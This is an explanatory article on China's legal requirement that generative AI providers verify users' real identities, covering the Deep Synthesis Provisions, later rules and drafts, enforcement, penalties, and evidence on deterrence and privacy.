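# China's real-name verification requirement for users of generative AI

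## What Chinese law requires, and of which services

Under Chinese law, any organisation or person that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China (a provider) must verify each user's real identity, for instance through a mobile phone number, and must not let unverified users publish through the service. This duty comes from Article 9 of the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the provisions on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The better-known Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), in force since 15 August 2023, do not contain this duty, although a draft did and many accounts cite them as its source.

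Real-name verification (实名制) means checking a user's legal identity before providing a service. Users can still post AI-generated videos under a nickname that hides their identity from viewers, as long as the provider can connect the nickname to a person. The authorities can then identify the user through the provider, because Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to support official inspections with data.

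The CAC wanted rules for deep synthesis because people were using it to spread illegal information, defame others and impersonate them for fraud, according to a note to its January 2022 draft (reprinted in Chinese in Creemers 2022, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*). Since a fake video does not itself identify the person behind it, an account tied to a phone number gives investigators a starting point.

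### From the Cybersecurity Law to Article 9

China's identity requirement predates generative AI. The national legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law on 7 November 2016, according to Lanzhou University's handbook of internet law, *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021). Article 24 obliges network operators to require real identity information from users when they supply internet access, domain names, telephone service, information publication or instant messaging, and to refuse service to anyone who withholds it. An amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's overview, *Artificial Intelligence in China*. It apparently renumbered Article 24 as Article 26, so anyone citing the article in a compliance document should check the number in the current official text.

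Article 24 applies to a list of services, and chatbots do not fit the list well. A conversation with a machine may not count as instant messaging, and a picture that only one person sees may not count as publication. The Deep Synthesis Provisions avoid much of this difficulty because they base the duty on the technology a service uses.

Their Article 9, in the translation carried by a database of AI laws as AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), combines a verification duty with a publication ban. Under the verification duty, providers must verify users' real identity "in accordance with law" through means such as:

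- a mobile phone number;
- an identity card number;
- a uniform social credit code, which is the registration number of a company or other organisation;
- the national online identity service, a state-run system that confirms a person's identity to a platform without giving it the identity document.

Under the publication ban, providers must not offer unverified users an information publication service, meaning a service through which users publish information. The ban is narrower than the duty to verify users, and much of the later disagreement stems from this difference.

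The words "such as" show that the list of verification methods is not exhaustive. The list also includes the social credit code, which suggests that an organisation can be the verified user. A firm could then hold an account without the provider identifying every employee who uses it.

The January 2022 draft already had both the duty and the ban, in nearly the same words, but the CAC added the list of ways to verify users only in the final text. It also changed who has to verify them. The draft counted organisations that give technical support to a deep synthesis service as providers. Article 23 of the final text defines these "technical supporters" separately, and Article 9 binds only providers, so a company that licenses its model to somebody else's app does not have the duty it would have had under the draft. The final definition of a provider also covers individuals as well as organisations,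 so a lone developer who opens a face-swapping site has to verify users.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions cover chatbots as well as deepfakes. They define "deep synthesis" as the use of algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and Article 23 includes "question-and-answer dialogues" among its examples for text. The same example appeared in the January 2022 draft, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the CAC did not add it in response to that product. Article 17 also requires conspicuous labels on the output of "smart dialogue" services that imitate a person. Discussions of chatbots often overlook the Provisions, probably because "deep synthesis" sounds like a term for deepfakes.

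Chinese lawyers read the definition this way. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) applies the Deep Synthesis Provisions to what it calls ChatGPT-type deep synthesis services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists text generation first among the covered technologies and adds that short-video platforms, AI dubbing tools and virtual idol apps may all fall within scope.

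### The clause that disappeared in 2023

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules specifically for generative AI, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 9 would have obliged providers to require real identity information from users in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law. The clause added no means of verification and no penalty of its own, but it would have settled that the law's identity duty applies to generative AI services whether or not they let users publish.

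The final Article 9 replaces the draft's sentence on identity with one about responsibility for content, as shown in Han Kun's comparison of the two versions, 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). In the English version, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the final article makes providers responsible as producers of online content and requires them to protect personal information. They must also sign service agreements with registered users that set out the rights and obligations of both sides. Such an agreement need not establish who the user is, since a person can accept terms of service under any name.

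The error about 2023 is easy to make because law firms and newsletters summarised the April draft when it came out, and those summaries are still online. The draft's identity clause also has the same number as the one in force, Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information, or to illegally retain inputs and usage records that could identify a user. This does not cancel the verification duty, because information that another rule requires a provider to collect is necessary. But it may limit how much a provider collects. A provider that has already satisfied Article 9 with a phone number would struggle to justify also collecting a scan of an identity card under Article 9 alone.

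The Interim Measures never mention identity verification, but Article 17 indirectly makes it relevant to some services. It requires a security assessment for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category the Measures do not define. The April draft would have required the assessment for every public generative AI service. The assessment criteria come from provisions that the CAC issued in 2018 with forums and live streaming in mind. Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, lists verification of users' real identity among the factors assessed, along with technical protection of personal information and internal content review.

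### Can anyone still use generative AI anonymously?

On the day the Interim Measures appeared, Jia and Wang (2023), writing in the newsletter Pekingnology, called the clause's deletion a major step for user privacy and said that "technically it now appears users can use the services anonymously." Their article, *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, compares the final text with the April draft but does not discuss the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which had already been in force for six months.

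Lawyers were more cautious. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* also reported that the clause had been removed, but warned that providers might still have to verify identity under the Cybersecurity Law. DLA Piper and a July 2026 client alert from Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, list verification as a current duty under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

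The law firms are right on the general question. A later rule displaces an earlier one where the two conflict, and the Interim Measures' silence does not create a conflict. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label images and video according to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which makes sense only if both sets of rules apply to the same services. The drafters may have cut the clause because it repeated existing law or because they wanted a lighter text, but Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions would remain in force either way.

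That does not make the anonymous reading worthless in every case. How much of it survives depends on the service.

When someone asks a public chatbot for help with a letter and shows the answer to nobody, the publication ban does not apply. The argument for letting that user remain anonymous is that Article 9 tells providers to verify users "in accordance with law", that this means the Cybersecurity Law, and that the services listed in that law do not clearly include chatbot conversations.

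The better reading of Article 9 is that a provider must verify a user who has the chatbot write a letter. Article 23 defines a user as anyone who uses the service to "make, reproduce, publish, or transmit information", and a person who has a letter written is making information. The verification duty would also add almost nothing if it reached only services that the Cybersecurity Law already covered. However, Article 9 does not expressly order the provider to turn the user away if verification fails. DLA Piper's summary is stricter than this wording, because it says providers must verify identity before they can release the service to users. A provider that lets unverified people chat still runs a legal risk, and a larger one if its chatbot needs a security assessment.

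For **a face-swap app with a public feed**, the readings mostly agree. Article 23 lists face swapping as an example, the feed is an information publication service, and an unverified user must not post to it. The Cybersecurity Law leads to the same result even without the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

The remaining disagreement is over whether verification is required for a user who makes a clip, saves it to a phone and never uses the feed. On the narrow reading, this user can stay anonymous. But a fraudster who wants to impersonate a relative on a video call needs only the clip. The CAC cited impersonation for fraud as one reason for the rules, so exempting private creation would miss one of their main targets. This is also the strongest reason to apply the verification duty to the private chatbot.

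A firm that runs a text generator for its own staff may fall outside the Interim Measures. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that enterprise-facing products may be exempt. But this exemption covers only the Interim Measures, which do not themselves require identity checks.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no matching clause. They apply to the use of deep synthesis technology "to provide internet information services", and a tool that only employees can reach is probably not such a service. Article 9 therefore likely does not apply to the firm, but for a different reason from the one people usually give. That changes once the firm opens the tool to customers. DLA Piper warns that the phrase "public within the PRC" is interpreted very widely, so a firm should not assume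 that business customers fall outside it. How Article 9 affects the company that supplies the underlying model depends on whether that company counts as a provider or a technical supporter. The Interim Measures treat anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider, but that definition does not carry over to the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

### The rules of 2026

Two texts from 2026 may require providers to know more about their users. The CAC and four other authorities adopted measures on human-like AI services on 10 April, effective 15 July. They cover services that simulate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions and virtual partners. They do not cover customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, educational services or scientific research.

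According to Latham & Watkins, Article 12 says service agreements must require users to register lawfully and supply necessary information, including their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user's life appears to be in danger, or the user appears about to suffer a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and promptly reach that contact. Providers must also take steps to identify minors and may not offer them virtual relatives or partners.

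Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, classifies Article 12 as a "user identification requirement". That label is slightly too strong, since a provider could know a user's age and her sister's phone number without knowing the user's legal name. The real-name requirement still comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which Latham & Watkins say continue to apply alongside the new measures. A companion app therefore holds a verified identity, an age, and the details of a second person who may never have used the app, which is more than an ordinary chatbot would hold.

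The other text, a draft revision of the Measures on Internet Information Services, would reach much further. The Measures have been the basic regulation for online services in China since 2000. The CAC published the draft on 3 July 2026 for a second public consultation (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026, in Chinese). The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94, according to *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex.

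Draft Article 19 would oblige providers of internet information services to require real identity information when they sign an agreement with a user or confirm that they will provide the service. They could not serve a user who refuses. The current ban under the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers only publication, but this one would cover the whole service. That would leave little doubt that private chatbot conversations also require identification. The draft lists the national online identity service, identity card numbers and social credit codes as means of verification but omits mobile phone numbers. The list is again open-ended, so the omission does not prohibit verification by phone number.

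The draft's other new requirement for AI providers is "dynamic" verification. At present, a provider can read Article 9 as requiring a check only at the start of the relationship. Draft Article 21 would have providers re-check existing accounts from time to time and verify again when an account behaves abnormally. If an account does not match its user's real identity or has been unused for more than six months, the provider would have to take measures ranging from sending a reminder to closing the account. Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster's news service that such checks can find and clear out accounts registered in bulk or under false identities (央视新闻, *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见*, 2026). Draft Article 20 would forbid using false or borrowed identities and giving others technical help to evade verification.

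The draft has a separate section on AI, titled "intelligent information services". 央视新闻 reports that it includes duties to manage and label generated content and limits on using algorithms to manipulate what users see. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) also reports a ban on forcing people to use AI services and stronger responses to serious AI safety risks, in *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). Neither account mentions an identity rule specific to AI. Such a rule may be unnecessary, because the general duty in draft Article 19 would already apply to an AI service offered as an internet information service.

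The comment period closed on 2 August 2026. On 27 August, lawyers at a Japanese firm still listed the revision as a draft in *China Legal Update* (射手矢, 森脇 et al., 2026). They noted that separate rules already govern identity checks and account management, and that the revision would restate them as part of the basic regime for internet services. Unless the revision has since been adopted, providers of generative AI should follow Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions and treat dynamic verification as a proposal.

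## How providers verify users, and how the rule is enforced

When someone signs up with a mobile number, the provider typically texts them a code to enter. The code proves only that the user has the phone, but it counts as identification because the phone company has already checked who the customer is. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law (formerly Article 24) requires carriers to obtain a customer's true identity before connecting a mobile line, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI provider therefore does not need the user's name, and an investigator can identify the user by matching the number the provider holds to the name the carrier holds.

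The other three means that Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lists work differently:

| Means | What it proves | What the provider holds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile number | The user controls a line that a carrier has registered to someone | The number | The registered subscriber is not the user |
| Identity card number | The number belongs to a real person, if the provider checks it against official records | The number, usually with a name | The user typed in another person's details |
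| Organisation code | The organisation exists | The code, and probably a contact person | The code does not show which employee used the account |
| National online identity service | The state platform recognises the user's credential | Normally just the result of the check | Somebody else uses the account after the check |

An identity card number alone may be weaker proof of identity than a phone number, because anyone who has copied the card number can type it in, whereas verification by text message at least requires the phone. Copies are easy to find. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes hackers compiling and selling personal details on the messaging app Telegram. A provider can stop people from using copied numbers by comparing the user's face with official records, but it must then handle biometric data as well.

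### What the apps ask for

Verification practices vary across the Chinese internet. China Media Project found that some sites require a name and phone number, others also require an identity card number, and Huawei's cloud software requires all of these plus a face scan.

Article 9 leaves AI services the same choice. Doubao (from ByteDance), DeepSeek and Qwen (from Alibaba) could each comply by verifying only a phone number, or could require more. Readers can check a service's current requirements in both its user agreement and its sign-up screen, since the two may differ. They can also open the service while logged out to see whether it answers questions without an account. If it does, it has not verified the person asking, even if it checks its registered users carefully.

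### The national online identity service

The fourth method moves the identity data from the provider to the police. The Ministry of Public Security, the CAC and four other departments issued the rules for it in May 2025, effective 15 July 2025.

A user enrols through the ministry's app with a national identity card and a face scan, according to an analysis of the draft rules by the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025). The user then receives a "web number" (网号), a string of letters and digits with no readable identity information, and a "web certificate" (网证), the credential that carries the number. To verify the user, a platform asks the state service. Under Article 8, the service should return only the result of the check if the platform does not need to keep details from the identity document. The CAC's joint rules also bar the platform from demanding those details separately,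 unless the user agrees or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

A web number hides the user's identity from the platform but not from the state. Each number corresponds to one person's identity information, so the police should be able to trace the user.

Enrolment in the national online identity service is voluntary. Wang (2025), in *New measure to ensure online safety*, reported that users who verify themselves in other ways must get the same service. Six million people had applied by the time the rules came out, according to government figures cited by China Media Project. A year after the rules took effect, the total was 40 million, according to Legal Daily's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026). By then, the service had carried out 280 million checks, about seven per enrolled person, and more than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites had connected to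 it.

Fewer than 4% of China's more than one billion internet users had enrolled in the service, so nearly everyone else must be verifying another way. Legal Daily lists WeChat, Weibo, Taobao, Baidu and Douyin among the platforms that offer one-tap login through the service. Its list includes no AI chatbot, although Baidu and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, each run one. Some platforms, including WeChat, also use the service in security checks to find accounts registered under the real name of someone other than the user.

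The government keeps adding references to the national service to other rules. The Ministry of Public Security counted 25 laws, regulations and policy documents that mentioned it as of July 2026. In November 2026 the CAC and ten other bodies issued rules for a "distributed digital identity", a blockchain-based credential that people can use to log in and manage accounts. Like the national service, it is voluntary. The police will verify individual applicants through channels such as the national service.

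### Records, complaints and disclosure

A verified account helps an investigator only if the provider can connect it to a particular video or conversation. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to review users' inputs and the service's outputs, with software or by hand, and to keep network logs. Article 16 requires them to embed marks in the output that do not interfere with its use, and to store log information as other laws prescribe. Article 16 does not specify how long to keep the logs, but Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law sets a general minimum of six months for network logs.

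Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a provider may supply AI output without a visible label if the user requests it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep a log of who received the file, again for at least six months. This record matters more when there is no visible label, because viewers have less warning that the content is AI-generated.

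Providers may keep logs for longer than six months, but Article 11 of the Interim Measures limits retention, so a provider needs a legal reason to keep everything indefinitely.

Article 10 requires a provider that finds illegal content to deal with it, save the records and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against the user, which can mean anything from a warning to closing the account. Article 12 requires every provider to run a channel where victims and other members of the public can complain, and to publish deadlines for responding. Under Article 13, app stores must check a deep synthesis service's security assessment and filing, and must act against services that break the rules, for instance by removing them.

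Two provisions govern disclosure to the authorities. Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to help inspectors, including those from the CAC, the telecommunications regulator and the police. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and national security agencies protect national security and investigate crimes. Both articles require the authorities or the provider to act lawfully, but neither mentions a court order.

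### A face-swap video, from sign-up to complaint

Suppose a man signs up for a face-swap app with his phone number, puts a colleague's face into a humiliating video, and posts it on a separate short-video platform.

At sign-up, the app records his phone number, which his carrier has already linked to his name. When he uploads the colleague's photograph, Article 14 requires the app to prompt him to notify her and get her consent, but does not expressly require it to check that he did. The app then generates the video, embeds its mark and logs the job under his account. The short-video platform separately records which account posted the video and when. It also had to verify him, because it lets users publish.

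The colleague sees the video and complains to the platform, which takes it down and saves the records. The platform cannot tell her who posted it, because Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids network operators to give personal information to others without the consent of the person concerned. So she goes to the police. They ask the platform for the phone number linked to the account, then ask the carrier for the subscriber's identity.

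The police may not need the face-swap app's records in this case, because the platform's identity check already identifies the poster. The app's check matters more when someone other than the maker posts the video, or when the maker sends it privately to a fraud victim instead of posting it. The police would then have to use the mark in the file to identify the app, and the app's logs to find the account.

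That second route fails more easily. Editing or re-recording may remove the mark, and then nothing in the file identifies the app. If the victim discovers the video a year later, the app may have deleted its logs. The person who made the video may also have used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account with its developer, so possibly no provider has a record of him.

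Both routes also depend on the phone line being registered to the person who used it. A subscriber may have lent or sold the SIM card, or a criminal may have registered it with stolen details. Even accurate records lead only to the subscriber, and the police still have to show that the subscriber was using the phone.

### Penalties for failing to verify

The Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fines. Article 22 refers to other laws, and for identity checks the obvious one is the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 64 of that law, the regulator first orders the provider to correct the failure. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, it faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about US$7,400 to $73,500), and the managers and staff directly responsible face fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 each. The regulator can also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke the provider's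 licence.

The 2025 amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, left these amounts unchanged and added only the power to close apps to these penalties. DigiChina's *Translation*, Stanford University's English version of the 2016 law, shows the same figures in the old Article 61. *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the amendment did raise the fines for breaching related duties. The table gives the fines for companies that refuse to correct a failure, or whose failure is serious or causes harm.

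| Duty | Before 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify users' identity | RMB 50,000–500,000 | RMB 50,000–500,000 |
| Keep network logs and meet other basic security duties | RMB 10,000–100,000 | RMB 50,000–500,000 |
| Stop and remove prohibited content | RMB 100,000–500,000 | RMB 500,000–2,000,000 |

The amended law lets the regulator impose a smaller fine along with the first warning for violations involving logs or prohibited content, and a fine of up to RMB 10 million in the most serious cases. Article 64 provides for neither fine when the violation concerns identity checks. A provider that skipped the checks but complied promptly when caught would ordinarily not be fined under that article.

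Chatbot providers may face even less risk of a fine. Article 64 punishes breaches of Article 26, whose list of services may not include private chatbot conversations. If the list excludes them, a provider that breaches only Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions probably cannot be fined under Article 64. If the regulator finds a larger security risk, it can still use Article 21 of those provisions to make the provider stop registering new users or suspend other services.

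### What regulators have penalised

Regulators have actively enforced rules on generative AI, mostly those on labels and content. In November 2025 the CAC issued warnings and correction orders and had apps removed from stores for not labelling AI-generated content properly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included impersonating public figures, a kind of misuse that identity checks are supposed to help trace.

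ByteDance is the best-known company to face action. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three of its products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively: the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), the virtual-character app Catbox, and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jimeng). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. The article doesn't mention a fine on the company or a problem with identity checks.

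By September 2026, regulators in a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua also reported that Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output and done more to comply with the labelling rules. Xinhua did not mention changes to how they verify users.

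One earlier case comes closer to the identity rule. In September 2025 the CAC published ten typical enforcement cases, including one against a technology company in Zhejiang province over the security assessment for deep synthesis services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. Identity verification is one factor in this assessment, but the published issue was the assessment itself.

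None of these actions, as reported, penalised an AI provider for failing to verify its users. This is only weak evidence that regulators ignore the duty. The campaign totals do not break down the violations of the 2,400 websites and apps by type, so some may have involved missing checks. The first step under Article 64 is an order to correct the failure, which a local regulator could issue without publicity. Phone registration is also cheap enough that most large providers have little reason to skip it. Still, the public record suggests that providers are more likely to face enforcement over labels and content than over verification.

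## Whether the rule deters misuse, and what it costs in privacy

Article 9 rests on the idea that people behave better when the authorities can trace them. South Korea had a similar law for online forums from 2007 until 2012, when the Constitutional Court of Korea struck it down. *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012), the court's judgment, explains the reasoning behind such a law. A user who knows that an illegal post can lead to prosecution or a claim for damages will take more care. If the user posts it anyway, the victim has a better chance of redress because the wrongdoer's identity is already on record. The judges still accepted both aims as legitimate.

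Chinese defenders of the rule also point to repeat offenders and bulk-registered accounts. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that people who spread rumours or run fake-account businesses often start again under a new company. He supports the July 2026 draft partly because it would blacklist serious offenders across platforms, which works only if platforms know who they are. Wang Limei, the professor who backed the draft's repeated identity checks, argued that removing fake accounts would also deprive paid posting groups of the means to spread illegal content.

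In *“网号网证”要来了,会怎样* (2024), an interview in the magazine 南风窗 about the national online identity service, Peking University legal scholar Hu Ling described how verification helps ordinary victims. Someone who has bought fake goods or suffered online abuse needs to know whom to sue, and the phone number behind the account can lead to a name.

Hu defends the identity service but does not claim that it deters much misuse. He said that years of real-name registration had not solved the problems of rumours, online abuse or the black market in accounts, and that identity checks cannot replace every other kind of regulation.

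### The train-crash story and the livestreamer videos

In April 2023 police in Gansu province noticed an article about a train that had supposedly killed nine road workers. They found versions of it, each set in a different place, on 21 accounts at Baijiahao, Baidu's blogging platform, according to CGTN's *China makes first arrest of man using ChatGPT* (2023). The police traced the accounts to a marketing company and arrested its legal representative, a man surnamed Hong. He confessed to using ChatGPT to write the story and varying the text to get past Baijiahao's check for duplicates, according to The China Project's *China makes first ChatGPT-related arrest for fake news*.

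The police found Hong through the accounts that published the story, not through the AI tool. Because China blocks ChatGPT, the police probably had no Article 9 record to consult. Neither source explains how they traced the blog accounts to the company, but the accounts' registration details are the obvious route. If so, the case supports verifying people who publish, which the Cybersecurity Law already required before the Deep Synthesis Provisions existed.

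The police held Hong on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence that is older and much broader than the new deepfake rules. They also mentioned those rules, and Fortune (2023) described the detention as one of the first enforcement actions under them. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told The China Project that the result would have been the same if Hong had made up the story "the old-fashioned way".

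The case is also slight evidence against deterrence, because the risk did not stop Hong from publishing through accounts that led the police to him by 5 May. But a single arrest cannot show how many other people decided against trying.

A Beijing court's ruling from March 2026 is a better example of redress. An internet user had published AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died, claiming that the host relied on pills and alcohol and had to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported that the court ordered an apology and compensation because users must check AI-generated content before they publish it. The defendant had also failed to label the videos or cite sources. According to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026), the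 court rejected the defence that AI had generated the content.

Supporters of verification have cases like this in mind, because the agency could not have won the order without a defendant to sue. But neither report explains how the agency identified the user, and the court punished the user for publishing the material. As in Gansu, the platform's records may have been enough to identify the user. Neither case shows that verification by an AI provider made a difference, which would require a case where the user was identified through the provider's records.

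### People the rule does not reach

Article 2 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions says that they apply to deep synthesis services in mainland China. A user who gets around the national firewall to reach a foreign chatbot, as Hong presumably did, is usually dealing with a company that has never applied Article 9. South Korea had the same difficulty with its real-name law, which YouTube avoided in 2009 by switching off uploads for users whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

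China may try to close this gap. In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law. Article 2 would make foreign organisations liable if they serve users in mainland China and break the law in ways that harm Chinese interests. The authorities could freeze the Chinese assets of some foreign offenders and bar them from the country, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). These penalties would matter much less to a company that already stays out of China than to one that does business there.

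The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, because someone who runs one on their own computer has no provider to check their identity. They would have to verify their identity only when they posted the result on a Chinese platform, and a fraudster who sends a cloned voice to one victim may never do that.

The third gap is accounts registered in someone else's name. Hu described fraud gangs that go to villages and buy identity cards, household registers, phone numbers and bank cards from elderly people and women left behind by migrant relatives. The gangs then open accounts in bulk, and the records lead to the villagers. Hu thinks accounts tied to the national identity service would be harder to abuse this way, because a phone number would no longer be enough to open one. The draft's repeated checks might also catch some of these accounts, but a gang that can buy a villager's documents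 may also be able to pay the villager to pass a face scan.

All of these ways around the rule take some planning. A student who makes a humiliating clip of a classmate on impulse will probably use an app already on their phone, registered with a real phone number. An organised fraud ring has the money and the motive to avoid being traced. Article 9 is therefore likely to work better against casual misuse than against the impersonation fraud that the CAC cited when it proposed the rules.

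### What happened in South Korea and on Chinese platforms

The relevant measurements come from public posts rather than AI services. South Korea's law took effect in July 2007 and required large websites to verify people before they could post. Users could still appear under nicknames, which makes the law a fairly close match for the Chinese rule.

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) compared posts on two political forums before and after South Korea's real-name law. One forum showed nicknames and the other already showed real names. The researchers searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same months of 2006, used as a control, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. Slanderous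 expressions also became less common. The real-name forum, where abuse was already rarer, changed little.

This is evidence that traceability can change behaviour, but whose behaviour changed is less clear. In the totals, most of the improvement came from people who posted often. But when Cho and colleagues followed individuals who had used swear words before the law took effect, the occasional posters improved and the frequent ones got worse. Some of the overall improvement may therefore reflect a change in who was posting. The study also covered only two sites, and its word list would miss users who stayed just as hostile in politer language.

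The Korean regulator's own research found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). The Constitutional Court of Korea relied on the regulator's evidence when it unanimously ruled the law unconstitutional in August 2012. The judges found no sign that defamatory posts had fallen significantly. They noted that users could move to foreign sites and that the police could often trace offenders through their internet addresses. A wrongdoer could also defeat the identity check by using someone else's name and registration number.

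In 2022, however, the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on forums run by public institutions, Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The majority thought that those forums required more responsibility from their users and that remedies after the event would be less effective. The duty the court objected to in 2012 covered most major websites, which makes it closer in scope to Article 9.

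Evidence from China is mixed. Li and Hui (2019), in *The Impact of Anonymity on Piracy*, studied more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums around the introduction of real-name rules in June 2017. Piracy fell very briefly, then rose above its earlier level. Perhaps the rules frightened users at first, until they noticed that nobody pursued them.

*User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found a more favorable result when it compared two investment platforms that introduced verification at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that verified its users, mainly because its most active members posted more carefully. The study found no evidence that self-censorship had lowered quality. But investors discussing shares have less to fear from the state than people discussing politics, so the study is a weak test of the harm self-censorship can do.

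In *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) studied a more political setting. They followed 166,725 popular users of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, who had posted in the 99 days before real-name registration began on 16 March 2012. Over the next 99 days, 57,155 of them (34.3%) posted nothing. Total posts dipped for about a month and then recovered, and the dip was not statistically significant.

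The team then matched 3,000 of the silent users with 3,000 similar users who had kept posting, and compared what both groups had written before the rule. The silent users had more often used terms such as "democracy" and "Cultural Revolution". Users who gave a mainland location had about twice the odds of falling silent as those who gave a location where the rule did not apply, such as Hong Kong or Taiwan.

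The 34.3% can't be read as the share of people whom the rule silenced, because some users stop posting in any three-month period and others may have opened new accounts. The politician Bo Xilai also fell from power on 15 March, the day before the rule began, and censorship probably tightened as a result. The list of telling words is ambiguous too, since it includes "Valentine's Day" and "Women's Day" alongside the political terms. The findings, which Fu and colleagues called preliminary, suggest that registration may discourage political speech without much affecting the total amount of talk.

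### From public comments to private chats

These findings apply fairly well to AI apps with a public feed, because their users also post for an audience. They are much weaker evidence about people who use a chatbot in private.

Readers can see and report an abusive comment, but usually only the provider can see a private request to clone a voice. Deterrence therefore depends on whether users believe that the provider checks and reports such requests. Providers have a duty to review inputs, but users who don't know this may think nobody is watching, while those who do may feel more closely watched in a private chat than on a busy forum.

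The type of misconduct matters too. People often swear in anger, and a reminder that they can be traced may stop them. Fraud takes preparation, and a person who expects to make money from it has reason to prepare a false identity. Piracy is probably a better comparison for fraud than swearing is, and the effect of real-name verification on piracy did not last.

None of these studies measured AI misuse. A convincing test of Article 9 would compare complaints about deepfakes before and after January 2023, or between services that introduced checks at different times. It would also help to know how often investigators used an AI provider's records to identify a suspect they could not have traced through a platform account. Without such figures, nobody can say how much fraud the rule has prevented.

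### Privacy objections and the replies to them

By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China used generative AI, and 76% of users asked it questions, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and tying the account to a phone number links those questions to a legal identity.

One reply is that Chinese law limits what providers collect, and that the national online identity service keeps users' identity documents from them. Officials explaining the 2024 draft rules for that service said it would stop platforms from using real-name rules as a pretext for collecting too much data.

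This reply covers identity documents but not conversations. A provider that never learns a user's name may still store everything the user typed, and the authorities can supply the name later. The Korean judges made a related point when they wrote that people who only read forums cannot defame anyone, so there was no need to verify them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom is in much the same position. But someone making a fake video for a fraud also works in private, and a provider cannot tell the two apart at sign-up.

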